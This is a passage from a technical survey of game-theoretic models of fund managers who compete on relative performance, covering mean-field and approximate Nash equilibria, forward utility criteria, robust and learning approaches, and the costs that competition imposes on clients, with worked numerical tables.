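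| Managers | Position, average of the others | Position, average of everybody | Equivalent sure gain, average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.68 | 4.03 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 3.78 | 0.0203 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 0.0215 |
| Infinitely many | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.0216 |

For three specialists, the limit gives exactly the right portfolio but overstates the equivalent sure gain by almost 40%, because it leaves out the rivals' own noise. The limit needs far fewer managers to be useful for predicting what they will hold than for predicting how well off they will be.

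The only reason the third column depends on group size is that it uses δ = 2 and θ = 0.5 without conversion. Lacker and Zariphopoulou found this dependence hard to interpret and thought leaving the manager out of the average would not change much.

### What an approximate equilibrium promises

Suppose the managers in a finite group use the policies from the limit. These policies are not quite a Nash equilibrium, but each manager may have little to gain from switching. If no switch can gain a manager more than ε, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, the approximate equilibrium that Frei and dos Reis used when an exact one did not exist. Here ε bounds what a manager loses by using the limit policy instead of a best response, and the theorems show that it tends to zero as the group grows.

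Dianetti and colleagues prove such a result for investors who have Epstein-Zin preferences and identical parameters. If N of them use the mean-field policies, none can gain more than ε by deviating, and ε is at most of order 1/N. This bound would be useful even if nobody could compute an exact equilibrium. A separate theorem shows that the exact equilibria of the finite games converge to the mean-field equilibrium as N grows.

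When managers differ, *Mean Field Game of Optimal Relative Investment with Jump Risk* (2021) builds each manager's policy by putting that manager's own parameters into the mean-field formula and taking the rivals' position from the mean-field equilibrium. These policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, and no manager has to know any particular rival's type. *Mean Field Game of Optimal Tracking Portfolio* (2025) also constructs an approximate equilibrium for managers who differ, provided their types converge as the group grows.

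In the example with evenly spaced tolerances, managers gain very little by switching from the limit positions to their best responses. If three specialists use the limit positions, the most cautious one holds 2.43 when the best response is 2.63. Switching would be worth 0.0008 a year to this manager, whose equivalent sure gain without rivals would be 0.03125. With ten managers, the gain from switching is 0.00004. This gain falls roughly like 1/n², faster than the guaranteed order, because the position error shrinks like 1/n and the loss grows with the square of that error.

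Even when ε is small, the guarantee covers only one manager switching at a time, and it does not mean that the managers are as well off as in the limit.

### Many managers but few stocks

Each stock's own noise disappears from the average only if the number of separate stocks grows with the number of managers. In practice, hundreds of managers may share a handful of sectors. Du and colleagues model this case by sorting managers into trading groups, each with its own stock. Their model reduces to the common market when there is only one group, and to full specialisation when each group has one manager.

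Suppose 300 identical managers with δ = 2 and θ = 0.5 divide equally among three stocks with the same coefficients as before. A shock to one stock now hits 100 managers at once and moves the population average by a third of its size. Each manager therefore hedges against the common noise and also against the shock to his or her own sector. The position is

2.5 / (1 − 0.5 × (0.64 + 0.36/3)) = 4.03,

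compared with 3.68 under full specialisation and 5 in a common market. Adding more managers to the same three sectors does not bring 4.03 any closer to 3.68. Competition adds 1.53 to each manager's Merton amount of 2.5, and a modeller who assumes that all own noise averages out would miss almost a quarter of that addition.

For exponential utility with consumption, Du and colleagues prove that the finite-population equilibria converge to the mean-field equilibrium and that the mean-field policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε tending to zero as the number of managers grows. Both results hold even when managers are unsure of the market's coefficients.

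### General utilities and a drift inferred from prices

The 2026 model of Souganidis and Zariphopoulou drops the requirements that utility be an exponential or power function and that managers know the stock's drift. The managers all trade one stock and use its price to update a shared estimate of the unknown drift. Because they have the same information, they can treat the estimate as the drift of a market in which everything is observable.

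This kind of learning is slow. If the drift in the small market is 3% or 7% with equal probability, the first estimate is 5%. After a year in which the stock's returns add up to 25%, one standard deviation above the average, the estimate rises only to 5.2%.

Managers maximise the expected value of J(X − C(m)), where J is the utility function, X is the manager's final wealth, and m is the distribution of all the rivals' final wealth. C may depend on any feature of m, such as its spread or a quantile. Let u(x) be the highest expected utility that a manager with initial wealth x can achieve without rivals. In the game, the same manager achieves u(x − f), where f is today's price of the claim C(m). The manager sets f aside to pay the claim and invests the rest as if alone. This resembles the no-arbitrage method for a common market, but the claim is harder to price because the managers' own trading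 determines what it will pay.

If C(m) is θ times the rivals' mean, f is θ times their mean wealth today, and everything becomes explicit. A manager's equilibrium wealth on any later date is

(stand-alone optimum started from x − θ·mean) + θ/(1 − θ) × (population mean of those optima).

The stock positions split in the same way. At the start the two parts add up to x, as they must.

A utility function whose risk tolerance is √(1 + x²) makes a good example. It behaves like exponential utility near zero wealth and like log utility for large wealth. In the small market with a known drift and one year to go, a manager without rivals holds 1.25 × √(x² + 1.0645). Suppose half the managers start with wealth 2, half with 6, and θ is 0.5:

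| Starting wealth | Position without rivals | Wealth left after setting θ·mean aside | Stand-alone position from there | Equilibrium position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.81 | 0 | 1.29 | 4.52 |
| 6 | 7.61 | 4 | 5.16 | 8.39 |

The average position is 6.45, but it would be 5.63 if every manager started with wealth 4. Inequality between funds therefore raises total risk taking, even though the utility depends on rivals' wealth only through its mean. This effect does not appear under exponential utility, because positions do not depend on wealth.

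When utility is exponential and C is nonlinear in the rivals' mean, the slope of f with respect to that mean replaces θ. Suppose the slope of C rises from 0.2 when the population is poor to 0.8 when it is rich. If the drift is known, managers then hold between 1.25 and 5 times their stand-alone amount, and they buy more stock after the market rises.

These results are based on the *master equation*. Its unknown is a function U(x, m, t), the best expected utility of a manager with wealth x at time t when the others' wealth has the distribution m. Because m is an argument of U, one solution covers every possible starting population. The standard theory assumes that players do not control their exposure to common noise, but fund managers control theirs by choosing stock positions, so Souganidis and Zariphopoulou need a second equation for the optimal position.

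For constant coefficients and exponential utility, Lacker and Zariphopoulou had already found the solution:

U = −exp(−(x − θ·mean)/δ − ρ(T − t)),

where δρ is the equivalent sure gain per year. In a common market ρ is μ²/(2σ²), the same as without rivals. The 2017 preprint prints a larger value for this special case, but its general formula reduces to the smaller one.

The new model passes from N managers to the limit by a formal calculation, without a proof that the finite games converge. It also leaves out the noise specific to each manager. If that noise were included, the method that makes the equations linear would no longer work.

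### Random coefficients and a floor on wealth

Fu and Horst (2025), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games with Epstein-Zin Preferences*, let interest rates, drifts and volatilities vary randomly and include noise specific to each manager. They prove a one-to-one correspondence between the equilibria in a suitable class and the solutions of a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE). When the coefficients are deterministic, they derive closed formulas for investment and consumption. When the coefficients are random, there is at most one equilibrium in this class, and it exists only if the BSDE has a solution.

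Their result also closes a gap in earlier work. Dianetti and colleagues had assumed that maximising Epstein-Zin utility amounts to maximising the drift of a BSDE, which is not always true. Fu and Horst show that the equilibrium found that way is still the only bounded one, at least when investors' elasticity of intertemporal substitution and its product with their risk aversion are both at least 1. In the limit, it makes no difference whether the average includes the manager. In the finite game, they leave the manager out and warn that, for these preferences, including the manager may not be equivalent.

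A different extension protects the client. Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan (2026), in *Mean field games with terminal state constraints*, require every manager's final wealth to stay above a floor c. Managers maximise the expected value of

X − (γ/2)(X − θA)²,

where γ is the weight on the squared gap. The procedure is again to fix A, solve for the best X and match the average. If the guess for A changes by one unit, the resulting average changes by at most θ, so repeated guesses converge to a single equilibrium.

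With separate stocks and no common noise, the best final wealth is

X = max(c, 1/γ + θA − hq/γ).

Here q is the price of money in each scenario relative to its probability, and the constant h makes the plan cost exactly the starting wealth. Campi and colleagues compute equilibria for a starting wealth of 5, a floor of 4.5, a drift of 0.1 and a volatility of 0.2 over one year:

| γ | θ | Average final wealth | Wealth at which the score peaks, 1/γ + θA |
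|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.16 | 5.87 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.71 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.81 | 4.11 |

The last column is important because in three of the four cases the managers already start with more than the wealth at which their score peaks, so extra money lowers their score. They short a stock with a positive drift and lose money on average, so only the managers in the second row resemble ones a client might hire. The quadratic criterion alone explains the short positions at γ = 2, although Campi and colleagues describe them as a way of protecting wealth.

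In that row, about 7% of managers finish exactly at the floor, and none finishes above 5.87. If all of them trade one stock instead, the benchmark rises and falls with their own wealth, so they take more risk. The formula for that case gives an average final wealth of about 5.34, but all the managers finish at the floor together in about a third of scenarios. The method covers these two extremes. Combining each manager's own noise with common noise would require managers to choose their exposure to each separately, which they cannot do with one stock.

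### Where the limit misleads

A small group may have no equilibrium even when the corresponding infinite population has one. The two managers with power utility, θ = 0.5 and tolerances of 2 and 5 had no equilibrium in the small market. An infinite population split equally between these two types has exactly one, with positions of 1.53 and 2.36. These positions look reasonable, and the mean-field calculation does not show that they are useless for the pair.

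An equilibrium can also exist with finitely many managers but disappear in the limit. Under exponential utility, a single manager with a weight of 0.5 was enough for an equilibrium to exist when all the rivals had a weight of 1. In the limit, that manager has no influence on the average, so ψ equals 1 and there is no equilibrium. The limit is arguably the better guide here, because the positions in the finite equilibrium were so extreme.

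The argument fails if one rival dominates, even in a large group. With the same stocks and weight as before, suppose there are 99 specialists, each with a tolerance of 2, and one giant with a tolerance of 200. The giant holds about 252 in its own stock, roughly a third of the group's total. Each small manager loses about 0.0058 a year to the giant's own noise, nearly as much as a manager loses to rivals' own noise in a group of three. The argument requires each manager's share of the average to be small, and having 100 managers does not guarantee that.

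Small closed peer groups cause the same problem in an industry of any size. If consultants compare each specialist with only two others, every benchmark contains the fund-specific noise of two funds, whether the industry has 30 managers or 3,000. A single population average can also give the wrong positions when peer groups are larger, if they sort managers by risk tolerance. In a common market with θ = 0.5 and equal numbers of managers with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3, a single average gives positions of 3.75, 5 and 6.25. If managers are compared only with others of the same tolerance, they hold 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The least tolerant managers then take a third less risk than the single average predicts, and the most tolerant take a fifth more.

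## When the market or the rivals' future policies are unknown

In a classical model, a manager choosing a best response already knows how prices will behave until the final date, when that date is, and what the rival will do on every date and in every scenario. Anthropelos and colleagues object to all three assumptions. Price models become less reliable over time. Managers roll their positions from one period into the next, and they change their goals after gains, losses and surprises. Even the rival may not yet know his or her own future policy.

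In the basic models, managers' positions are constant and do not depend on the final date. Positions can depend on it if volatility is random, or if managers with exponential utility also consume.

### A utility that starts from today

Anthropelos and colleagues build on forward performance criteria, which Musiela and Zariphopoulou introduced for a single investor. A classical utility function applies on the final date and the manager works backwards from it, whereas a forward criterion starts from today's preferences and changes as the market evolves.

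Take two managers, and let R = X₁/X₂^θ be the first manager's relative wealth. The rival's policy β can be any admissible process, and the first manager sees it only as time passes. The forward criterion V(R, t) must meet two conditions:

- Under every policy the manager could use, V has no tendency to rise. A process with this property is a supermartingale.
- Under at least one policy, V has no tendency to rise or fall, which makes it a martingale. This policy is the forward best response.

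So at best, the manager stays as satisfied, on average, as they are now. The classical value function has the same two properties, but the final utility determines its values on earlier dates, whereas here the manager sets V today and extends it forward.

Power utility shows how the extension works. Suppose both managers trade one stock, and the rival currently holds the fraction β of wealth in it. The manager's best fraction is the one found earlier,

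α = δμ/σ² + θ(1 − δ)β,

with today's values of μ, σ and β. At this α, relative wealth has an equivalent sure growth rate of

g = (δ/2)(μ/σ − θσβ)² + ½θ(1 − θ)σ²β².

The criterion has to offset this growth to keep V from rising, so its value at time t is U(R·exp(−G)), where U is the initial power utility and G is the total of g up to time t.

For manager 2, with δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, a year in which volatility doubles halfway through might look like this:

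| Half-year | Drift | Volatility | Rival's fraction | Manager 2's fraction | g per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.0275 |
| July to December | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0056 |

G reaches 0.0166 by the end of the year, so relative wealth of 1.017 in December counts for as much as 1 did in January. Manager 2 did not need to foresee the jump in volatility or the rival's retreat.

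A classical manager who knows that volatility may change will often hedge against the change in advance. A manager using a forward criterion has no reason to, because the criterion adjusts to whatever happens. The method therefore replaces a forecast with a flexible preference. The drawback is that nobody can tell a client in January which utility function the manager will be using in December.

### The forward Nash equilibrium

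A forward Nash equilibrium consists of a criterion and a policy for each manager. If both managers use their equilibrium policies, both criteria are martingales. If only one manager switches to another policy, that manager's criterion is a supermartingale, so the switch brings no expected gain.

With power utility, the two best-response equations are linear and have a unique solution unless their determinant is zero. If managers 2 and 3 compete in a common market with θ = 0.5, manager 2 holds μ/σ² times wealth in stock and manager 3 holds twice that. These multiples are 1.25 and 2.5 today, and fall to 0.31 and 0.63 if volatility doubles tomorrow. The formulas have the same form as those of Basak and Makarov, who assumed constant coefficients, so their conclusions about imitation and opposition also hold when the coefficients are random.

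The results for other utilities are less complete. In a common market, Anthropelos and colleagues fully solve the best-response problem only for starting criteria whose inverse marginal utility is a weighted mixture of power functions. The equilibrium remains unsolved for these criteria because each manager's appetite for risk depends on relative wealth and hence on the other's policy. With separate stocks, even the best response is generally intractable outside power and log utility.

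### Why the criterion can rise for specialists

In a common market, where both managers can trade everything and the market is complete, g is a sum of two squares with positive coefficients, so it is never negative. The criterion therefore always falls over time. The same relative wealth is worth less later because the manager could have earned more in the meantime.

Under asset specialisation the market is incomplete, and g can be negative. Suppose a very cautious manager, with δ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, faces a rival who holds 2.5 times their wealth in stock. All stocks have the small market's drift and volatility.

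- If they share one stock, the manager holds 1.25. This cancels all the risk in R, which grows at a sure 3.1% a year.
- If their stocks are separate and have a correlation of 0.64, the manager holds 0.91. The rival's own noise stays in R, and the equivalent sure growth rate is −2.7%.

In the second case the criterion has to rise, because even the best policy leaves the manager worse off on average. Relative wealth of 0.97 after a year then has the same value as relative wealth of 1 at the start. If the rival moved into cash, the manager's g would be positive again and the criterion would start to fall.

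### What the managers still have to see

Each manager must see the other's current policy. Anthropelos and colleagues defend this assumption partly by noting that funds publish their returns. If both funds traded the same single stock, frequent returns would be enough to work out the policy. A fund that loses 3% on a day when the stock loses 2% must hold 1.5 times its wealth in the stock. Quarterly returns reveal much less, since the fund may have traded many times in between. Anthropelos and colleagues suggest that managers might estimate the rival's likely results after each report and act on that estimate until the next one, but they leave such a model for future work.

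The managers also need to know today's drift, which they can learn only slowly from prices. With a volatility of 0.2, the average return over 25 years still has a standard error of 4 percentage points, almost as large as the 5% drift they are trying to measure.

### Setting the utility one period ahead

Because real funds review performance at intervals, *Predictable Relative Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) applies the forward approach at discrete dates, with N managers. At the start of each period, the managers know the possible returns for that period and their probabilities, but nothing about later periods. They then fix the utility that will apply at the end of the period, which is what "predictable" in the title means. Utility is exponential, and each manager is included in the average used as their benchmark.

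In one version of the small market, a stock gains 25% or loses 15% over the year with equal probability, so its return has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. A manager with δ = 1 and no rivals holds 1.28 in this stock, close to the Merton amount of 1.25. This holding is worth as much to the manager as a sure gain of 0.0316, so the utility for the end of the year is today's utility with 0.0316 subtracted from wealth. If the three managers all invest in this stock and θ is 0.5, they hold 4.09, 5.11 and 6.13 instead of 4, 5 and 6. Next January they enter new probabilities and repeat the calculation.

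In the main model of Liang and colleagues, each manager trades a separate stock. All the stocks are more likely to rise in a bull market than in a bear market, and nobody can trade this common factor directly. The best response is explicit for any number of rivals, and for extreme rivals it differs sharply from the continuous-time formula. Suppose manager 2 has one rival and their stocks have a correlation of 0.64:

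| Rival's position | Best response, yearly trading | Best response, continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.82 | 3.78 |
| 20 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 34.5 |

With yearly trading, manager 2's best response never exceeds 10.14. When the rival's position is huge, only the scenario in which the rival's stock rises matters to manager 2, who picks the best portfolio for that scenario. Liang and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a rival's influence on the other managers stays bounded even as the rival becomes risk neutral and its position grows without bound.

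They also give an example in which a manager shorts a stock with a positive expected return. The manager's stock has an expected return of 0.08%, the rival's has −2.9%, and the two are positively correlated. Both managers have δ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.9. Without a rival, the manager would hold 0.008. In equilibrium the rival shorts about 0.54 and so gains when the market falls, and the manager shorts 0.0098 to keep up. This can happen without forward criteria, since the earlier best response for specialists, (δμ + θσs)/(ν² + σ²), is also negative if the rivals' average exposure s is negative enough. Lacker and Zariphopoulou excluded such cases by assuming that every stock has a positive drift.

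Yearly returns can also be skewed, which a continuous-time model with constant coefficients does not capture. Liang and colleagues report that investors dislike skewness in either direction, but this doesn't hold in every market. With the mean and standard deviation fixed at 5% and 20%, a lone manager with δ = 1 holds 1.08 if the stock usually gains 15% but loses 35% one year in five, and 1.62 if it usually loses 5% but gains 45% one year in five.

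Finding an equilibrium is harder than finding a best response. Liang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for identical managers and for two different managers, but say the case of many different managers is still open. In the limit of infinitely many managers, they find exactly one equilibrium within the exponential family if every stock has a positive expected return. Competition then always increases the stock position.

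### Utility that reacts to market shocks

In the continuous-time model of Anthropelos and colleagues, the criterion drifts up or down but does not react to each market shock. *Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* drops this restriction and adds consumption. Each manager's power utility is multiplied by a random weight, and the manager chooses how strongly this weight reacts to the market.

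A single manager without rivals is enough to show the effect. If z is the weight's sensitivity to the stock's shocks, the best fraction in stock becomes

δ(μ + σz)/σ².

For a manager with δ = 2, setting z = −0.05 makes money matter less after the market has risen and lowers the stock position from 2.5 to 2. A manager with δ = 1.6 and z = 0 would also hold 2. The paper presents the freedom to choose z as useful for inverse problems, in which the modeller looks for preferences that explain a given portfolio. This freedom also makes the preferences harder to test, since a suitable z can explain almost any portfolio.

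Consumption rates also become random, whereas they are deterministic when the criterion does not react to shocks. For n managers, the paper obtains a best response but establishes an equilibrium only in a restricted setting. The problem is easier in the limit of infinitely many managers, where the equilibrium consumption rate solves an equation that contains the population's distribution given the common noise. The solution is explicit if part of the preferences' dynamics is the same for all managers.

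### Planning for the worst market

Du and colleagues keep exponential utility and a fixed final date but give the managers only ranges for the drift and the two volatilities of each stock. A robust Nash equilibrium combines policies with a particular choice of coefficients from these ranges:

- Given the coefficients, the policies form an ordinary Nash equilibrium.
- Given the policies and the other stocks' coefficients, the coefficients of each stock give every manager who trades it the lowest expected utility that the ranges allow.

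The second condition requires all managers who trade a stock to assume the same worst case for its drift. In other robust investment games, each manager can assume a different worst case, even though the stock can have only one drift.

When the managers trade a common stock, they agree in equilibrium on which drift and volatility are worst. Suppose the drift in the small market lies between 0.03 and 0.07 and the volatility between 0.2 and 0.25. In equilibrium, every manager's net position (the position minus θ times the rivals' average) is positive, so they all fear a drift of 0.03 and a volatility of 0.25. The equilibrium positions therefore fall from 4, 5 and 6 to 1.54, 1.92 and 2.30. Outside equilibrium the managers might disagree, because one who holds 2.5 while the rivals average 10 has a net position of −2.5 and so fears a high drift.

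Competition can change the worst case when there are several stocks, but not in a common market. Du and colleagues show this algebraically for two equally large groups, each with its own stock, where only the first group cares about relative wealth. For example, suppose both stocks have a drift of at least 0.05, own noise of at most 0.12 and common noise between 0 and 0.16, and that the competitive group has a tolerance of 1 and the other group a tolerance of 3.

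The managers in the second group plan for common noise of 0.16 and hold 3.75 each. Their gains make the population average rise and fall with the common noise. A competitive manager's own stock offsets this, but only if it reacts to the common noise as well. The manager's relative wealth has an exposure to common noise of

nσ₁ − 0.3θ,

where n is the net position in the first stock and σ₁ is that stock's common volatility. The worst σ₁ is the one that makes this number largest in absolute value:

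| θ | Worst σ₁ | Position of each competitive manager | Exposure if σ₁ = 0 | Exposure if σ₁ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.16 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 6.61 | −0.29 | 0.27 |

At θ = 0.95, low volatility is the greater danger, because it would leave the manager without a hedge while the rivals gain. A manager who is cautious about the model therefore plans for low volatility and buys more of the stock. The position is 6.61, whereas it would have been 4.55 with σ₁ = 0.16.

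The high volatility is the worst case for θ up to 0.49, and the low volatility is the worst case for θ from 0.93. Between these values, neither volatility is the worst case for the portfolio designed for it, so the theorem gives no equilibrium. At θ = 0.7, for example, a portfolio designed for σ₁ = 0.16 does worst at σ₁ = 0, and one designed for σ₁ = 0 does worst at σ₁ = 0.16.

If the lowest possible common volatility is above zero, the formula that Du and colleagues print for the upper threshold gives too low a value. With volatility ranging from 0.08 to 0.16 and tolerances of 0.5 and 3, the formula gives 0.71, while the inequality in their proof gives 0.89.

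The worst case is also less pessimistic than its name suggests, because for each stock it is the worst case for the managers who trade that stock. Competitive managers therefore assume the lowest drift for their rivals' stocks, even though they would like that outcome best. This assumption does not change their positions, but it makes their expected utility look better.

### Managers who disagree about the drift

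A manager can also treat the drift as a fixed but unknown number and learn about it from prices. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou let all managers share one estimate. In *Relative wealth concerns with partial information and heterogeneous priors*, Deng, Su and Zhou (2020) let managers start from different beliefs about the drift.

With exponential utility and a common stock, such a game is easy to solve. Suppose a manager's belief about the drift is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Without rivals, the manager initially holds

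δm/(σ² + vT),

where T is the time to the final date. Uncertainty about the drift adds to the risk of the stock, and it adds more over a long horizon because a wrong drift does damage every year. As time passes, the manager puts the current mean, the current variance and the remaining time into the same formula.

A manager's best response is still the solo position plus θ times the rivals' average position, whatever the rivals believe. Averaging the best responses across managers then gives the equilibrium.

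Take three managers with tolerance 2 and weight 0.5 who expect drifts of 3%, 5% and 7%. Over a horizon of ten years, it matters a great deal whether they are certain of these figures or attach a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to them:

| Expected drift | Certain, no rivals | Certain, equilibrium | Learning, no rivals | Learning, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.92 | 2.58 |
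| 5% | 2.5 | 5 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 7% | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.15 | 3.57 |
| Total | 7.5 | 15 | 4.62 | 9.23 |

Competition adds 7.5 to the total if the managers are certain and 4.6 if they are learning. It also makes their disagreement less visible in their holdings. Without rivals, the optimist holds more than twice as much stock as the pessimist, but in equilibrium only 38% more. Their estimates converge slowly. After ten years of watching the same prices, the highest and lowest are still 2.5 percentage points apart.

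This solution assumes that managers learn from prices and not from each other. A pessimist who sees an optimist's large position attributes it to a different starting belief, never to better information. With separate stocks, the calculation is much harder because each manager has to predict how the rivals will revise their estimates.

### The same uncertainty under each approach

The approaches can give very different answers. Suppose the three original managers, with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3, trade the same stock, which has a known volatility of 0.2. Their best guess for its drift is 5%, give or take 2 percentage points.

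| Approach | Equilibrium positions | What the managers must still know |
|---|---|---|
| Forward criterion | 4, 5, 6 | Today's drift and volatility |
| Learning, one-year horizon | 3.96, 4.95, 5.94 | A probability for each possible drift; the final date |
| Learning, ten-year horizon | 3.64, 4.55, 5.45 | The same |
| Worst case between 3% and 7% | 2.4, 3, 3.6 | The limits of the range; in general, the final date |

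In every row, the managers also need either the rivals' current holdings or enough about their preferences to work them out.

The forward managers treat the best guess as the truth. Learning makes little difference over one year. Managers who plan for the worst case cut every position by 40%, permanently, because they never narrow the range however much data they collect. Anthropelos and colleagues make the related criticism that robust methods in general require someone to choose the set of possible models at the outset.

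If the drift turns out to be 3%, manager 2 loses 0.01 a year by planning for 5% and nothing by planning for the worst case. If it turns out to be 7%, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04 respectively. A manager who considers both outcomes equally likely therefore loses twice as much on average by planning for the worst case, 0.02 a year instead of 0.01.

The forward approach has its clearest advantage when managers trade separate stocks, because the rivals' future behaviour then matters as well. Du and colleagues restrict managers to stock positions fixed in advance as functions of time, and a learning manager must forecast the rivals' learning. A forward manager with power utility needs to know only the rival's current position.

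## Judging the model: risk taking, clients, prices and real funds

In the exponential game with one stock and identical managers, each manager holds π = M/(1 − θ), where M = δμ/σ² is the Merton portfolio. The managers could not do better by agreeing on other positions, because each one's net position is still M. But their clients bear the whole position π, and a client who cares only about his or her own wealth gets no benefit from rival funds rising and falling at the same time.

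### What the client loses

Take a client who owns a fund outright, has the same risk tolerance as its manager and ignores other funds. The client's equivalent sure gain per year is πμ − π²σ²/(2δ). At the equilibrium position this equals

(1 − 2θ)/(1 − θ)² × δμ²/(2σ²),

where the last factor is what the Merton portfolio would be worth to the client. With δ = 2 and the stock of the small market:

| θ | Stock position | Manager's equivalent sure gain (relative wealth) | Client's equivalent sure gain (own wealth) |
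|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 0.0625 | 0.0556 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6.25 | 0.0625 | −0.078 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.0625 | −0.5 |

These figures are calculated from the model, not measured from any fund. At θ = 0.5 the position is twice the Merton amount, and the expected gain of 0.25 a year only just compensates the client for the risk. The client would do equally well holding cash, and cash is better at any higher θ. The threshold of 0.5 does not depend on the drift, the volatility or the risk tolerance.

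Small competition weights do the client little harm, because the loss is roughly proportional to θ² when θ is small. At θ = 0.1 the client loses about 1% of the gain from holding stock.

When managers differ, the most cautious clients lose the most. In the equilibrium with positions of 4, 5 and 6, clients with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 have equivalent sure gains of −0.12, 0 and 0.06. With Merton portfolios they would have had 0.031, 0.063 and 0.094.

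A client who understands the game can get some protection by selling half the fund to somebody else or by hiring a more cautious manager. Withdrawing money does not help, because a manager with exponential utility holds the same amount of stock in a smaller fund. Suppose all three managers have tolerance δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, and one client switches to a manager with δ = 1. That fund's position falls from 5 to 3.5, and the client's equivalent sure gain rises from zero to 0.0525. The rival managers respond by cutting their positions to 4.5, so their clients gain 0.0225 each without doing anything.

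### How much depends on exponential utility

The harm to clients comes largely from exponential utility. Göll's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Expected Utility Maximization for Competitive Agents*, solves the same additive game for managers with log utility. Each manager ends up with exactly the wealth of a log investor who has no rivals, so a client with log utility loses nothing.

This happens because each manager sets aside money to match the rivals. A manager with log utility who has half as much left over makes a bet half as large, which cancels the extra stock held to keep up, but a manager with exponential utility makes the same bet however little is left. The two effects also cancel under power utility if all managers have the same risk tolerance.

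If the managers' risk tolerances differ, competition moves their positions towards each other. For example, if the three managers have equal wealth, power utility and the additive criterion with θ = 0.5, they start with 2, 2.5 and 3 times their wealth in stock. Without competition, they would hold their Merton fractions of 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75. The total is the same in both cases, but with competition the first manager's client bears too much risk and the third's too little.

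Under the ratio criterion, competition lowered the holdings of the two bolder managers to 1.61 and 2.32, and their clients lose because the managers take too little risk. The loss is 13% of the equivalent sure growth rate for the client with δ = 2 and 15% for the one with δ = 3, which is far short of the whole benefit of owning stock.

### A planner for the managers is not a planner for the clients

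Göll also asks what a central planner would do for a group of competing managers. The benchmark is Pareto optimality, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In most games, a Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

Her planner gives each manager a weight and, for every possible total wealth, divides the money to maximise the weighted sum of the managers' utilities. That maximum, as a function of total wealth, is itself a utility function, so the planner can invest all the money as a single investor would. The last step is to choose the weights so that each manager's share costs exactly what that manager brought in. Göll assumes that every payoff has a single market price.

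In every scenario, each manager ends with the same wealth under the planner's solution as in the Nash equilibrium. In the small market, the planner would therefore also choose 4, 5 and 6.

The planner's sum leaves out the clients, and including them changes the answer. Suppose three identical managers with δ = 2 and θ = 0.5 all cut their positions by 10%, from 5 to 4.5. Each manager loses 0.000625 a year and each client gains 0.0225, 36 times as much. The managers lose so little because they start at their own optimum, where a small change has almost no effect on them. But if the rivals hold 4.5, each manager's best response is 4.75, so maintaining the cut would need a rule, such as a cap on stock holdings.

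### When trades change the stock's return

So far the stock's return has not depended on what the managers do. That is hard to believe of managers who double their holdings together. Bäuerle and Göll (2023), in *Nash Equilibria for Relative Investors with (Non)linear Price Impact*, let the managers' average position π̄ change the drift:

dS/S = (μ + απ̄) dt + σ dW.

Each manager is small, but the group acts on the market like one large investor. With exponential utility, the game has exactly one constant equilibrium unless α takes one critical value. For n identical managers, each compared with the average of the others, the position works out as

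π = μ / ((1 − θ)(σ²/δ − α/n) − α).

For three managers with δ = 2 in the small market:

| α | Position, θ = 0 | Position, θ = 0.5 | Drift, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 1.88 | 3.16 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 3.75 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | −30 | −0.25 |

When α is positive, each manager buys more both because the rivals hold stock and because the managers' combined purchases raise the expected return. At α = 0.005, competition more than triples the position, compared with doubling it without price impact. Even with a drift of 11%, a position of 12 is worth −0.12 a year to the clients.

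At the critical value of α, the denominator is zero and no constant equilibrium exists. Competition lowers this value from 0.015 to about 0.0086. Above it, the managers all switch from holding the stock to shorting it, which drives its expected return below zero and makes the short positions profitable. Bäuerle and Göll describe the trading near the critical value as very aggressive and report similar behaviour for power utility.

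If price impact grows faster than linearly with the average position, a manager has no best response. The extra return multiplied by the position grows faster than the quadratic penalty for risk, so a larger bet is always better. If the impact grows more slowly than linearly, every manager has a best response to constant rivals, but there may still be no equilibrium. Bäuerle and Göll note that measured price impact grows more slowly than linearly. In their numerical example with two managers, such an impact leads to smaller positions than a linear one.

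The assumption that buying raises the drift is questionable. When the managers all buy at once in this model, they still pay the old price for their shares and then benefit from faster growth. Göll's thesis points out that in many other models of price impact, large traders get worse prices because of their own orders. A negative α may therefore be closer to the truth, and the first row of the table shows how it restrains the managers.

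### When somebody has to sell the stock

Fujii (2025), in *Mean-Field Price Formation on Trees with a Network of Relative Performance Concerns*, lets supply and demand determine the return. There are infinitely many managers, all with exponential utility. At each date the stock moves up or down by a fixed factor, and the probability of an upward move adjusts until the managers want to hold exactly the stock on offer, worth L per manager. Fujii thinks of the managers as trading desks that may also owe clients a payment at the end, but the main effect is clearest without these debts.

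If the time steps are short and the debts negligible, the stock's excess return over cash is approximately

(1 − θ) σ²L/δ,

with population averages for θ and δ. A manager with tolerance δᵢ and weight θᵢ holds ((1 − θ)δᵢ/δ + θᵢ)L. Suppose a third of the managers have each of the tolerances 1, 2 and 3, all have the same weight, and L is 2.5:

| θ | Excess return | Positions of the three types | Equivalent sure gain, client with δ = 2 |
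|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 | 0.0625 |
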